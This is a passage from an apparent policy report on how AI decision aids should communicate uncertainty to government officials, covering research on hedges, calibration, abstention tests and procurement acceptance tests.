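| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
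| Remote or exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 5% or less | 0–1% |

A risk of 25% is "unlikely" on all three scales, so an official who should act at 20% could interpret the word correctly and still make the wrong choice. The scales also differ on a 60% chance, which is "likely" on both intelligence services' scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Language models learn from documents that follow each of these scales and from far more that follow none, so a developer has to choose one scale and make the aid use it consistently.

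A decision aid should give the numerical range beside each probability term, because printing the scale elsewhere in the report is not enough. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what the IPCC's sentences meant to them. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings came closer to the intended ones when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term.

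Both the IPCC and the US agencies also separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. A fair coin and a district that nobody has surveyed may both get "50%", but only the district's figure is likely to change when someone collects data. If an aid reports only "medium confidence", the reader has to guess whether it means a middling probability or middling evidence. Under the Aqua Book, the UK government's manual for analysts, they should work out the uncertainty in their results and explain it to whoever commissioned the work. An AI aid should meet the same standard.

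A percentage on its own can be ambiguous too. "A 30% risk of food shortage in the district" could mean that three in ten seasons like this one end in a shortage, or that 30% of households will run short this year. The note has to make clear which meaning is intended.

Developers have no strong technical reason to prefer either words or numbers for expressing uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to use either form and scored how well the expression matched the model's internal confidence. On three sets of questions, the best method using words scored 0.76 to 0.78, and the numerical method scored 0.78 to 0.81. Without such training, the number a model gives when asked may be of little use. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the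 quality of their explanations.

Colours can mislead in the same way as words, though they look simpler. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people, about half of them students, answer customer emails with an AI that ranked eight possible replies. One group saw a decimal beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second.

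| AI's scores for the first and second reply | Traffic lights | Correct, decimal group | Correct, traffic-light group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The red light seems to have discouraged some people from choosing the right answer, while two yellow lights prompted them to compare the replies. Two emails are too few to show which format is better, particularly since the groups also differed on an email that the AI got right. But any scale with only a few steps, of colours or words, will exaggerate some small differences and hide some large ones. If an aid must use colours, its developer should at least make the colour change at the decision threshold.

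### First-person and impersonal doubt

A language model can express doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but the figure is probably 70 per 1,000") or impersonally ("It is not clear, but..."). *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared such phrases in an experiment where 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubt made people agree with the engine less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

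This is modest evidence for using the first person, because a significant result beside an insignificant one doesn't prove that the two differ. It also applies better to a chat window than to a ministry, where a briefing note passes through several people before it reaches a director. By then, nobody can tell whether "I" refers to the model or to the official who pasted its answer. "The aid found no survey of this district after 2021" avoids that confusion and gives the director something to check.

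Leaving out doubt can make people rely more on an answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which words like "definitely" and "clearly" raised people's trust even in wrong answers. In the cross-language experiments described below, people relied even more on answers with no marker of certainty than on answers that began with something like "I'm certain".

### A general warning or confidence in each answer

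Many AI products carry one permanent warning that the system can make mistakes. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested what such a warning adds. The study asked 272 Americans, recruited online, to judge whether 40 people earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, job and education. Most participants also saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Some of them were told only that the AI was 80% accurate. Others saw its confidence in each prediction, or how accurate it had been for similar people, as estimated by a second model trained to find where the first tended to make mistakes.

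The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the figures were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The last two columns compare the odds that a participant followed the wrong advice with the odds for participants who saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following an error marked with high confidence | Odds of following an error marked with low confidence |
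|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The general statement made no significant difference to the score or to either kind of error. Showing confidence in each answer did help, mainly by about doubling the odds that people followed the AI when its prediction was correct. Across the AI's eight errors, the harm from misleading confidence figures roughly cancelled the benefit of accurate ones. An aid whose confidence is wrong more often than in this experiment could therefore leave its users worse off than if it gave no figure, so a ministry should calibrate an aid before working on the display.

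The two kinds of detailed information did not differ significantly. But "right for 60% of similar districts" gives an official a reason as well as a number, and a developer can calculate it from a large enough local calibration sample.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found a gain of similar size. They asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's ranked suggestions. Participants who also saw the probability of each suggestion, as a number and a coloured bar, were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, so those who saw the probabilities were less overconfident. They would still have done slightly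 better by always accepting the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

The probabilities had a different effect on participants who said they knew plants or animals well. These participants became less confident, which the researchers consider appropriate. Officials who know a district may likewise treat the aid as a second opinion, while newcomers may defer to it.

One confidence figure per answer is too coarse for a long document. The South African policy draft had 67 references, and a "90% reliable" label at the top would not have helped anyone find the six invented ones. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a tool that helps users find and assess doubtful passages in a long answer. A ministry can get much of the benefit by requiring the aid to mark each figure and reference that it could not trace to a document.

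### Hedges in other languages

A hedge that works in English may not work in the language an official reads. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted three language models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in every answer. People who reported advanced skills in each language then rated how certain the phrases sounded.

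The models' wording followed the habits of each language. GPT-4o, a leading model when the study began in 2024, used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its answers contained a weak phrase such as "I think". In a second experiment, 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese saw the start of an AI's answers to hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

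| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: share of all answers that were wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o: share of strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: share of all answers that were wrong | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: share of strongly worded answers that were wrong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| How often people relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

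Rathi and colleagues measure overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. This share was higher in every other language than in English, and for GPT-4o in Mandarin it was 18%. Much of the difference arises because the models were less accurate in those languages. GPT-4o's strong wording gave some indication of accuracy in every language, since those answers were wrong about a third less often than its answers in general. Llama's gave almost no indication in any language, and in German its strongly worded answers were wrong as often as its other answers.

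The models hedge more in Japanese, but this may not protect readers from wrong answers. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because "I think" is so common in Japanese that readers no longer take it as a sign of much doubt. They also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese. Multiplying the error rate by the rate of reliance gives an 11.7% chance that a reader accepts a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds certain in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English. These figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese. They also combine errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, so they are better for comparing the two languages than for predicting how often readers will accept wrong answers.

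All five languages have a lot of text online and many speakers whom researchers can recruit there, so a ministry can't use the study to learn how hedges work in Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Dictionaries translate Swahili *labda*, Hausa *watakila* and Amharic *minalbat* as "perhaps", but officials might take one of these words to mean a 30% chance and another to mean 60%. Civil servants may also hedge out of courtesy to a superior when they have no doubt.

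A statistics office could find out in a few weeks which phrases convey uncertainty clearly in local languages. Because translated English phrases may sound odd or convey the wrong degree of certainty, it would ask 20 or so officials to write how they would tell a director that a figure is nearly certain, probable, doubtful or unknown. A second group would assign a percentage to each phrase, and the office would drop any phrase that readers interpret very differently. It would then repeat the bilingual experiment with officials who read both languages, using questions about local statistics. Many Nigerian officials write in English and talk in Hausa, so the same person may need different wording in a memo and in a voice message. Finally, the developer would check how often the aid is wrong when it uses each phrase. Until someone has done this testing, the safest course in these languages is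 to put a number beside every hedge.

### What officials do with ranges

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or people paid to take part online. They didn't have to answer to a director or defend a budget. Studies of officials rarely involve AI, but they show how officials treat uncertain evidence.

The largest question is whether officials notice a range at all. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops in places such as Mexico City, Lagos and Dakar. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment before and after seeing the results of two hypothetical studies. Vivalt and Coville varied whether the results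 were better or worse than the participant expected, and whether they came with narrow intervals, wide ones or none.

People changed their expectations more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. The second finding is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test. In a simulation based on the results, a typical participant who read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide. An ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1 points, with a range 3.2 points wide. The officials began with higher expectations and narrower ranges than the researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

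But the same officials and aid staff did respond to wide intervals when they allocated money, even though a wide interval did not make them more cautious about a large estimated effect. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence for cash transfers had wide intervals (plus or minus 5 points instead of 2), they gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more.

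Vivalt and Coville also found that people took more account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent interval, or when they also saw the range that contains the middle half of the distribution. Officials may therefore take more account of precision when they read "based on 12 villages" than when they read "plus or minus 9 points", and a note can include both.

Officials seem to care more about where data came from than about how precise it is. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 officials and aid staff to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes. Government officials would accept an effect on enrolment 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country rather than another region, and 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Both figures are larger than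 the 5.1-point median effect of 36 real cash transfer programmes. Government officials would accept an effect only 1.4 points smaller in exchange for a much narrower confidence interval, which was not significantly different from zero, while aid staff would accept one 6.2 points smaller.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian mayors changed their beliefs in response to research and valued larger studies more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Designers can't rely on officials to ask where an aid's data came from, so a figure based on another country's data should never look like a local one.

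*From scientific models to decisions* (Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 emergency officials and 17 scientists in New Zealand. The scientists talked about data quality and probability distributions, while the officials wanted to know what the uncertainty meant for their plans. One official asked for its "short-term practical implications" instead of "a level of uncertainty". For a food-storage decision, this means telling the official whether the choice would be the same at both ends of the range.

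### Prior views, incentives and blame

Good wording can still fail if officials accept only the advice they already agree with. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. They think civil servants may have become more alert to bias after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

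In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found that staff of the World Bank and the UK's aid department interpreted data in line with their ideology, and made different choices depending on whether the same outcomes were presented as losses or gains. A briefing note could counter the second bias by stating both the losses and the gains, such as "30 seasons in 100 end in a shortage and 70 do not".

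The most discouraging evidence comes from Ethiopia, where officials often had little use for information of any kind. Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, surveyed 626 local officials in and around Addis Ababa. Only 7% could estimate the frequency of power cuts in their area to within 10% of what residents reported. The researchers gave randomly chosen districts a "report card" of local survey results on public services and residents' priorities. It had no measurable effect on the chief administrators' knowledge, priorities or budgets. When the researchers later offered new report cards on topics of the officials' choice, only 14% of administrators were willing to spend at least five minutes on a form to get one, and another 5% would spend that long on a form to avoid one.

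An earlier Ethiopian experiment had a better result. For *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani surveyed 1,831 officials in 382 organisations about basic facts such as population and school enrolment. Nearly half the officials made errors of at least 50%. Briefings sent through the usual civil service channels reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation. The two results are compatible because Rogger and Somani asked about the same facts that the briefings contained, two weeks after delivery, while Agness and colleagues looked for changes in knowledge and policy between four months and two years later. Officials may have little reason to acquire information if nobody rewards them for using it, as a World Bank article on the earlier experiment suggests. Better wording won't solve that problem, but officials might seek out the information if they had a deadline and a director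 who expected an answer.

Supervision can also change how officials use a doubtful figure. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of cases. The predictions averaged about 155 days and were rough, with a typical error of 58 to 93 days, depending on the group.

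The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people with long predicted spells of unemployment. Instead, caseworkers gave more help to people with short predicted spells, who were already likely to find work, and were more likely to see them again within a month. Arni and Körtner's explanation is that caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong, but a long spell is less surprising in a hard case. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but caseworkers who believed a case was easy without seeing a prediction did not work harder on it, which is consistent with the explanation.

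The same could happen with an AI forecast of school attendance or vaccine coverage. If a district officer's supervisors see "82%", the officer has reason to focus on keeping the result above 82%. Showing supervisors the range as well might reduce the pressure, since a result of 76% would then be unremarkable, but nobody in the Fribourg experiment saw predictions with a range.

None of these studies varied how an AI aid expressed uncertainty to officials in a data-sparse state, but such an experiment is feasible. *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* reports an experiment that sent randomly varied invitations to nearly 9,000 national officials in Tanzania, India and Peru. *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making* sets out a plan to compare policy notes written with and without AI in twelve countries, including Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria. A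 trial like this could also randomly assign one of two ways of wording uncertainty, at little extra cost.

### Does stating doubt do harm?

Some officials and advisers prefer to leave uncertainty out of briefings because they fear it will make readers distrust the source, delay decisions or give people an excuse to do nothing.

Telling people that a figure is uncertain appears to reduce their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Most of the drop in trust came from verbal statements of doubt, while numerical ranges had little effect. This is another reason to prefer "between 9 and 11 million" to "there is some uncertainty about this number".

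Changing the advice later may reduce trust more than admitting doubt at the start. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found in experiments that people distrust experts who never change position, because that suggests bias, but also experts who do, because that suggests ignorance. Participants were much more willing to follow advice from an algorithm. An AI aid may therefore be freer than a human adviser to revise a figure, though these participants stood in for citizens, not officials.

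Delay is a more serious concern, and the evidence on it is thin. *The Biases of Policymakers* reports that World Bank and UK aid staff were more averse to risk in policy decisions. Some of the New Zealand officials chose conservative options to avoid dealing with uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville's participants moved money to research, which could be a kind of delay or a sensible purchase of better information.

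A confident figure can also give officials an excuse. Arni and Körtner cite research on American bail decisions, in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended. A note that states the doubt and still recommends an action makes either excuse harder to use.

The opposite view is that false certainty does more damage. The best evidence for it comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where people decided whether to accept an AI's choices. When the researchers added hedges to every wrong choice and no correct ones, acceptance of wrong choices fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct choices went from 79% to 74%, a change that could be due to chance.

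Suppose an aid gives 100 answers and 80 are right. At these rates, hedging would lead officials to accept about five fewer wrong answers and, if the smaller change is real, four fewer right ones. Hedging hardly matters if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, but it is clearly worthwhile if a wrong answer does three times as much harm, as in the earlier example of an official who needs three hours to fix a wrong figure.

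But no real aid can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. When the AI in this study hedged according to its own uncertainty, it missed some errors, and people's acceptance of those errors rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people treating unhedged answers as safe. The case for stating doubt therefore depends on how well the aid can detect its own errors.

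In *Beyond Quantification* (2025), Delacroix and colleagues object to both sides. According to Flynn's (2025) summary, they argue that a percentage suits a question whose answer is merely unknown, but not one that people can legitimately interpret in different ways. For example, a medical AI might be highly confident about a patient's symptoms but miss signs of abuse at home. The paper proposes that doctors, teachers and judges decide together how the AI systems in their professions express doubt.

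This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits disputed figures such as Papua New Guinea's population, where the rival counts matter more than any percentage. However, an official deciding whether to store food still has to judge whether the risk is above or below 20%, and a paragraph about competing perspectives won't help with that. The note should therefore include both a number for the decision and a sentence about what that number leaves out.

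### A briefing note

Suppose an aid produces this sentence about an invented Northern District:

> Northern District may face elevated food insecurity this season (confidence: medium).

The official can't tell how large the risk is, what "medium" describes or what to do. As in the earlier example, storing food costs 2 million and prevents a loss of 10 million. A usable note might read:

| Part | Text |
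|---|---|
| Advice | Store food in Northern District before the roads flood on about 1 October. Place the order on 10 September unless the price check below shows normal prices. |
| Estimate | The chance of a food shortage this season is about 30%. Storing food is worthwhile above 20%. |
| Range | The chance could be as low as 18% or as high as 45%. The aid gave a figure of about 30% in 40 past cases, and 12 of them ended in a shortage. |
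| Data | Satellite images of the district's fields from August 2026. The 40 past cases come from neighbouring districts between 2019 and 2025. |
| Reason for doubt | Nobody has measured a harvest in Northern District since 2021. Fields that look the same from above may yield less there than in the neighbouring districts. |
| What would change the advice | Normal grain prices in the district market. Prices were normal in 16 of the 40 past cases, and only one of those 16 ended in a shortage. |
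| Next step | The district food officer phones five traders by 8 September. The director of food reserves confirms or cancels the order on 10 September. |

A director who reads only the first two rows still gets the decision, the deadline and the number. The advice holds across most of the range. If the true chance is 18%, storing food costs an average of 0.2 million more than it saves, and if it is 45%, storing food saves an average of 2.5 million more than it costs. The phone calls are worth making because they could reverse the decision. If the past cases are a fair guide, ordering food only when prices are high would cost an average of 1.45 million a season, compared with 2 million for ordering it every time.

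The row on doubt has to depend on what causes the doubt. If the figure exists in a report that the aid could not find, the row should name the report and the office that holds it, and the next step is to ask for it. If official sources disagree, the row should give each source's figure instead of the range, and the note should show whether the difference affects the decision. For example, a ministry ordering vaccines for Papua New Guinea might find that it would need a different order for 9.4 million people than for 11.8 million, and would then have to decide whether ordering too few or too many would be the less serious mistake.

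## Checking the signal before purchase and in use

The note on Northern District backs its 30% with 40 past cases. A ministry about to buy an aid rarely has such a record for its own country, so it has to create one with an acceptance test, which the aid must pass before the ministry pays.

### An acceptance test

1. *Collect local cases with verified answers.* For a language model, these are questions about the country's own statistics, phrased as officials would ask them. For a predictive model, they are recently measured villages or districts. As with the training set described earlier, the statistical office should use unpublished figures and include some questions that have no answer. A commercial model's vendor may keep a copy of any question sent to it, so the office should hold half of them back for later tests.

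2. *Fix the pass marks before anyone runs the aid.* They should cover the accuracy of answers at each level of confidence, the lowest acceptable answer rate and the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty follows from the costs of error that the ministry wrote down at the start.

3. *Run the aid as officials will use it,* with the same instructions, documents and languages. Results from the developer's country hold-out tests help in drawing up a shortlist but can't replace this step.

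4. *Score each region, group and language separately.*

5. *Compare the aid with two trivial rivals.* A language model should beat a policy of always abstaining, and a predictive model should beat a forecaster who gives every case the average frequency, like the base-rate aid in the measles example.

In an invented test of a language model, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns nothing:

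| Language | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 63 | 7 | 30 | 42 |
| Hausa | 100 | 33 | 17 | 50 | −18 |
| Both | 200 | 96 | 24 | 80 | 24 |

Overall, the aid scores better than one that always abstains, which would score zero, but in Hausa it does not, even though it abstains more often there. Officials who ask in Hausa would therefore be better off without it. The ministry could buy the aid for English only, or have it abstain more in Hausa and test it again.

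### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the aid marks some answers "90%", and the ministry wants to know whether they are really right only 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of failing an honest aid and wants an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The usual formula for the number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The ministry therefore needs about 70 independent cases. What it can conclude from them depends on where it sets the pass mark:

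| Rule for 70 answers marked "90%" | Chance of passing if 90% are right | Chance of passing if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the aid if 12 or more are wrong | 96% | 23% |
| Pass the aid only if 8 or fewer are wrong | 74% | 4% |

Under the first rule, the ministry has to prove that the aid is overconfident, and nearly a quarter of aids that are right 80% of the time would pass. The second rule requires the vendor to prove that the aid is not overconfident, but it rejects a quarter of aids whose stated confidence is accurate. It suits decisions in which false reassurance does great harm, and a vendor who believes the aid failed by chance can pay for a second test with new questions.

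The cases must also be independent. If the office takes five questions from each survey report and errors on the same report have a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2) and the test needs 140 cases.

The 70 cases must all be answers marked "90%", and the aid might give that mark to only one question in five. The office would then have to write 350 questions, which takes about 60 hours at ten minutes each. Judging each language or region separately takes another 70 marked answers per group. With eight groups, the first rule would wrongly fail at least one group about 30% of the time even if the aid's "90%" marks were accurate, so a single failed group is a reason to test that group again before rejecting the aid.

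### Why counting abstentions is not enough

An aid that often abstains looks careful in a vendor's demonstration. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether language models abstain because their chance of being right is too low or merely because the prompt suggests it. The study used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short factual question, a confidence target and the number of points an abstention would earn. In some prompts, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

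| Average abstention rate, 12 checkpoints | No target | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention at the 75% target from 20% to 91%. A stricter target should produce more abstentions, but raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the line and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. A vendor could add such a line the day before a demonstration and make the aid seem cautious without improving its judgement.

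Moon therefore recommends checking three things, and a ministry can build each into its acceptance test.

*Is abstention available?* The tester counts how often the model abstains with and without an explicit invitation to do so. A model may guess simply because its prompt lacks an instruction allowing it to decline, and adding one can fix that.

To check whether the threshold affects when a model answers, the tester asks the same questions at several thresholds. The model should not answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Without the extra line, checkpoints broke this rule on between 1% and 40% of questions. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, so even a ministry with almost no verified data can run the check on hundreds of questions. But a model that always abstains would pass, so passing doesn't show that an aid is good.

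*Which questions does the model decline?* The tester also makes the model answer the questions it declined, to see how many it would have got right. If an aid answers 50 questions and gets 35 right, but would have got 30 right of another 50 it declined, it is declining questions almost at random. Moon compared each checkpoint with a policy that declined equally often, but chose the questions whose answers the model rated least likely to be correct. On average, the checkpoints gave up about seven more correct answers per 100 questions declined than that policy did, though the result varied widely between checkpoints and changed with the grading method.

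Grading is hard because models often abstain without using a plain phrase such as "I don't know". Under the bare rule, more than a third of abstentions had no such phrase in the first sentence. A simple program that searched for these phrases matched human-checked labels on 84% of replies, while a language model used as a grader matched them on 97%. A ministry should define an abstention in writing and have two people grade a sample of the replies.

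The problem may be partly that the models don't apply the target even when they have the probability. Moon gave each checkpoint its own answer and a stated chance that it was correct, then asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

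Leading commercial models do better on the second check. Moon reports that the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of both 75% and 90%, all four scored below a policy of always abstaining. They still abstained too little, which only the comparison with that policy reveals. Those models now have successors, so a ministry should test the version it is being offered.

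### A threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a target, a separate program can enforce one. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether that answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these replies into calibrated probabilities, and the program released only answers whose probability was above the target. As the target rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the answer rate fell, as it should, from 46% to 17% to 4%.

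At the 50% target, this scored about 7 points more per 100 questions than the "I abstain" line, with a right answer worth 1 point. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. The gain at 50% probably came from answering far more questions, because the program was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

Those results used calibration questions from the same collections as the test. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA's quiz questions and applied it to PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, it scored lower at the 75% target than it would have by always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm. A vendor who calibrates an aid on general knowledge and sells it for district statistics probably risks the first failure, so the calibration questions should be local. There don't need to be many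 of them, since for one model the program scored slightly below always abstaining at the 75% target with 100 calibration questions and slightly above it with 200.

Training one model to follow targets was less successful. Moon trained it on targets of 50% and 90%, and it then answered 17% of questions at a target of 30% but 31% at 50%, although a stricter target should lead to fewer answers. RLEC, from He and colleagues, did follow targets absent from its training, so the failure is specific to Moon's method and not to training in general. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question also raised the answer rate of Moon's model at the 75% target from 1% to more than 93%. An official who likes short answers could easily type that sentence, so an acceptance test should include a few such harmless changes of wording.

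### A readiness checklist from medicine

Medical researchers have tried to combine several of these tests in one list. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. All five ranked the Indian test patients perfectly. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, their ranking was little better than chance and their calibration error was between 0.68 and 0.76. Prediction sets meant to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time did so for 21% to 25% of these patients.

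The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled those in with typical Indian values, and the disease was much rarer there. The test was deliberately harsh, but similar conditions arise when a ministry installs a foreign risk score in clinics that don't record half of its inputs.

The checklist gives 2 points for each criterion a model meets, 1 for a near miss and 0 for a failure. The models scored between 2 and 4 out of 16. The last column below shows how a ministry could adapt each criterion.

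| Criterion | Pass mark in the kidney study | Change for a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking in the new place | AUC of at least 0.85 | Set the mark according to the decision |
| Calibration in the new place | Error of at most 0.10 | Look hardest at risks near the decision threshold |
| Change in calibration between places | At most 0.05 | Drop it, since an aid that is equally bad in both places passes |
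| Coverage in the new place | At least 90% | Keep it, and state the number of cases |
| Change in coverage between places | At most 0.05 | Drop it, for the same reason |
| Share of cases with one definite label | At least 70% | Report it only beside the error rate of those labels |
| Gap in calibration between groups | Less than 0.05 | Require enough cases in each group |
| Public code | Automatic pass | Give no points, but require access for testers |

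The models earned few points, and most of those meant little. The logistic regression passed the sixth criterion because it gave every Boston patient a single definite label, but only 23.7% of those labels were right. That is exactly the share of Boston patients who had the disease, as it would be if the model had labelled everyone ill. Eniolade acknowledges that definite labels are meaningless without coverage, but models still earn points for them on the checklist.

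The list also omits a sample-size calculation, an assessment of the consequences of errors, a comparison with trivial forecasts and a monitoring plan, all of which a ministry would need. Adding up points is another weakness, because a good score on one criterion can offset a dangerous failure on another. Requiring a pass on every criterion that affects the decision would be safer.

### Outcomes that arrive late or contain errors

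An aid that passes its checks before purchase can still go wrong in use, and the evidence may take years to appear. Officials can check a forecast of food shortages within a season, but to check an estimate of child deaths they may have to wait for the next household survey. That survey could come after the vendor's contract has ended, or not at all.

The ministry can at least keep the records that a later evaluation will need. For every answer, it should store the date, the model version, the question, the answer, the stated confidence and what the official did. It can also write into the contract at least one outcome that staff can measure early, such as the wealth of 50 randomly chosen villages or the harvest in 20 districts.

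Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated aid look overconfident. Suppose 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right, but the ministry's key is wrong for one question in 20. Then only about 85.5% will match the key, and the aid will fail the 70-case test about three times in ten instead of once in 23. A second person should check the key, using a sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. Correcting only the second group could only raise the aid's score, which would favor the vendor. Where official figures conflict, as for Papua New Guinea's population, the question doesn't belong in the accuracy score, but the office can grade separately whether the aid reported the rival figures.

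### Outcomes seen only where the state acted

A more serious bias arises when the aid's advice determines where anyone collects data. Suppose an aid rates 100 districts for the risk of a failed harvest. The ministry stores food in the 40 districts rated high-risk, and only the staff who deliver it report on the harvest, so the ministry gets no reports from the other 60.

| Districts | Number | Aid's stated risk | Failed harvests | True rate | Reported to the ministry |
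|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received food | 40 | 60% | 24 | 60% | Yes |
| Received no food | 60 | 10% | 18 | 30% | No |

The aid's stated risk is a third of the true rate in most of the country, but the ministry's records show it as perfectly calibrated. At the earlier costs of 2 million to store food in a district and 10 million for an unprepared shortage, the 18 unreported failures cost 180 million. Storing food in all 60 districts would have cost 120 million. The error wastes 60 million a season, and more reports from the 40 districts would never reveal it.

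A small audit could detect whether the true risk of harvest failure is 30% when the decision aid says 10%. Each season, the statistical office could pick 20 of the 60 districts at random and send someone to ask about the harvest. It should find about two failures if the true risk is 10% and about six if it is 30%. If the office treats five or more failures as a warning, it would raise a false alarm 4% of the time and catch the error 76% of the time. Over two seasons, with a warning at eight or more failures in 40 visits, it would catch the error 94% of the time. These figures assume that districts fail independently. A drought that hits many districts at once makes one season's audit less informative, so the office should spread its visits across the country and over several years.

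Since the office visits a third of the districts without food, each one it visits represents three. The six failures found in the audit therefore represent 18, and adding the 24 reported by delivery staff gives 42, the correct national total. This calculation doesn't work if the office chooses which districts to visit because someone complained or a road was open.

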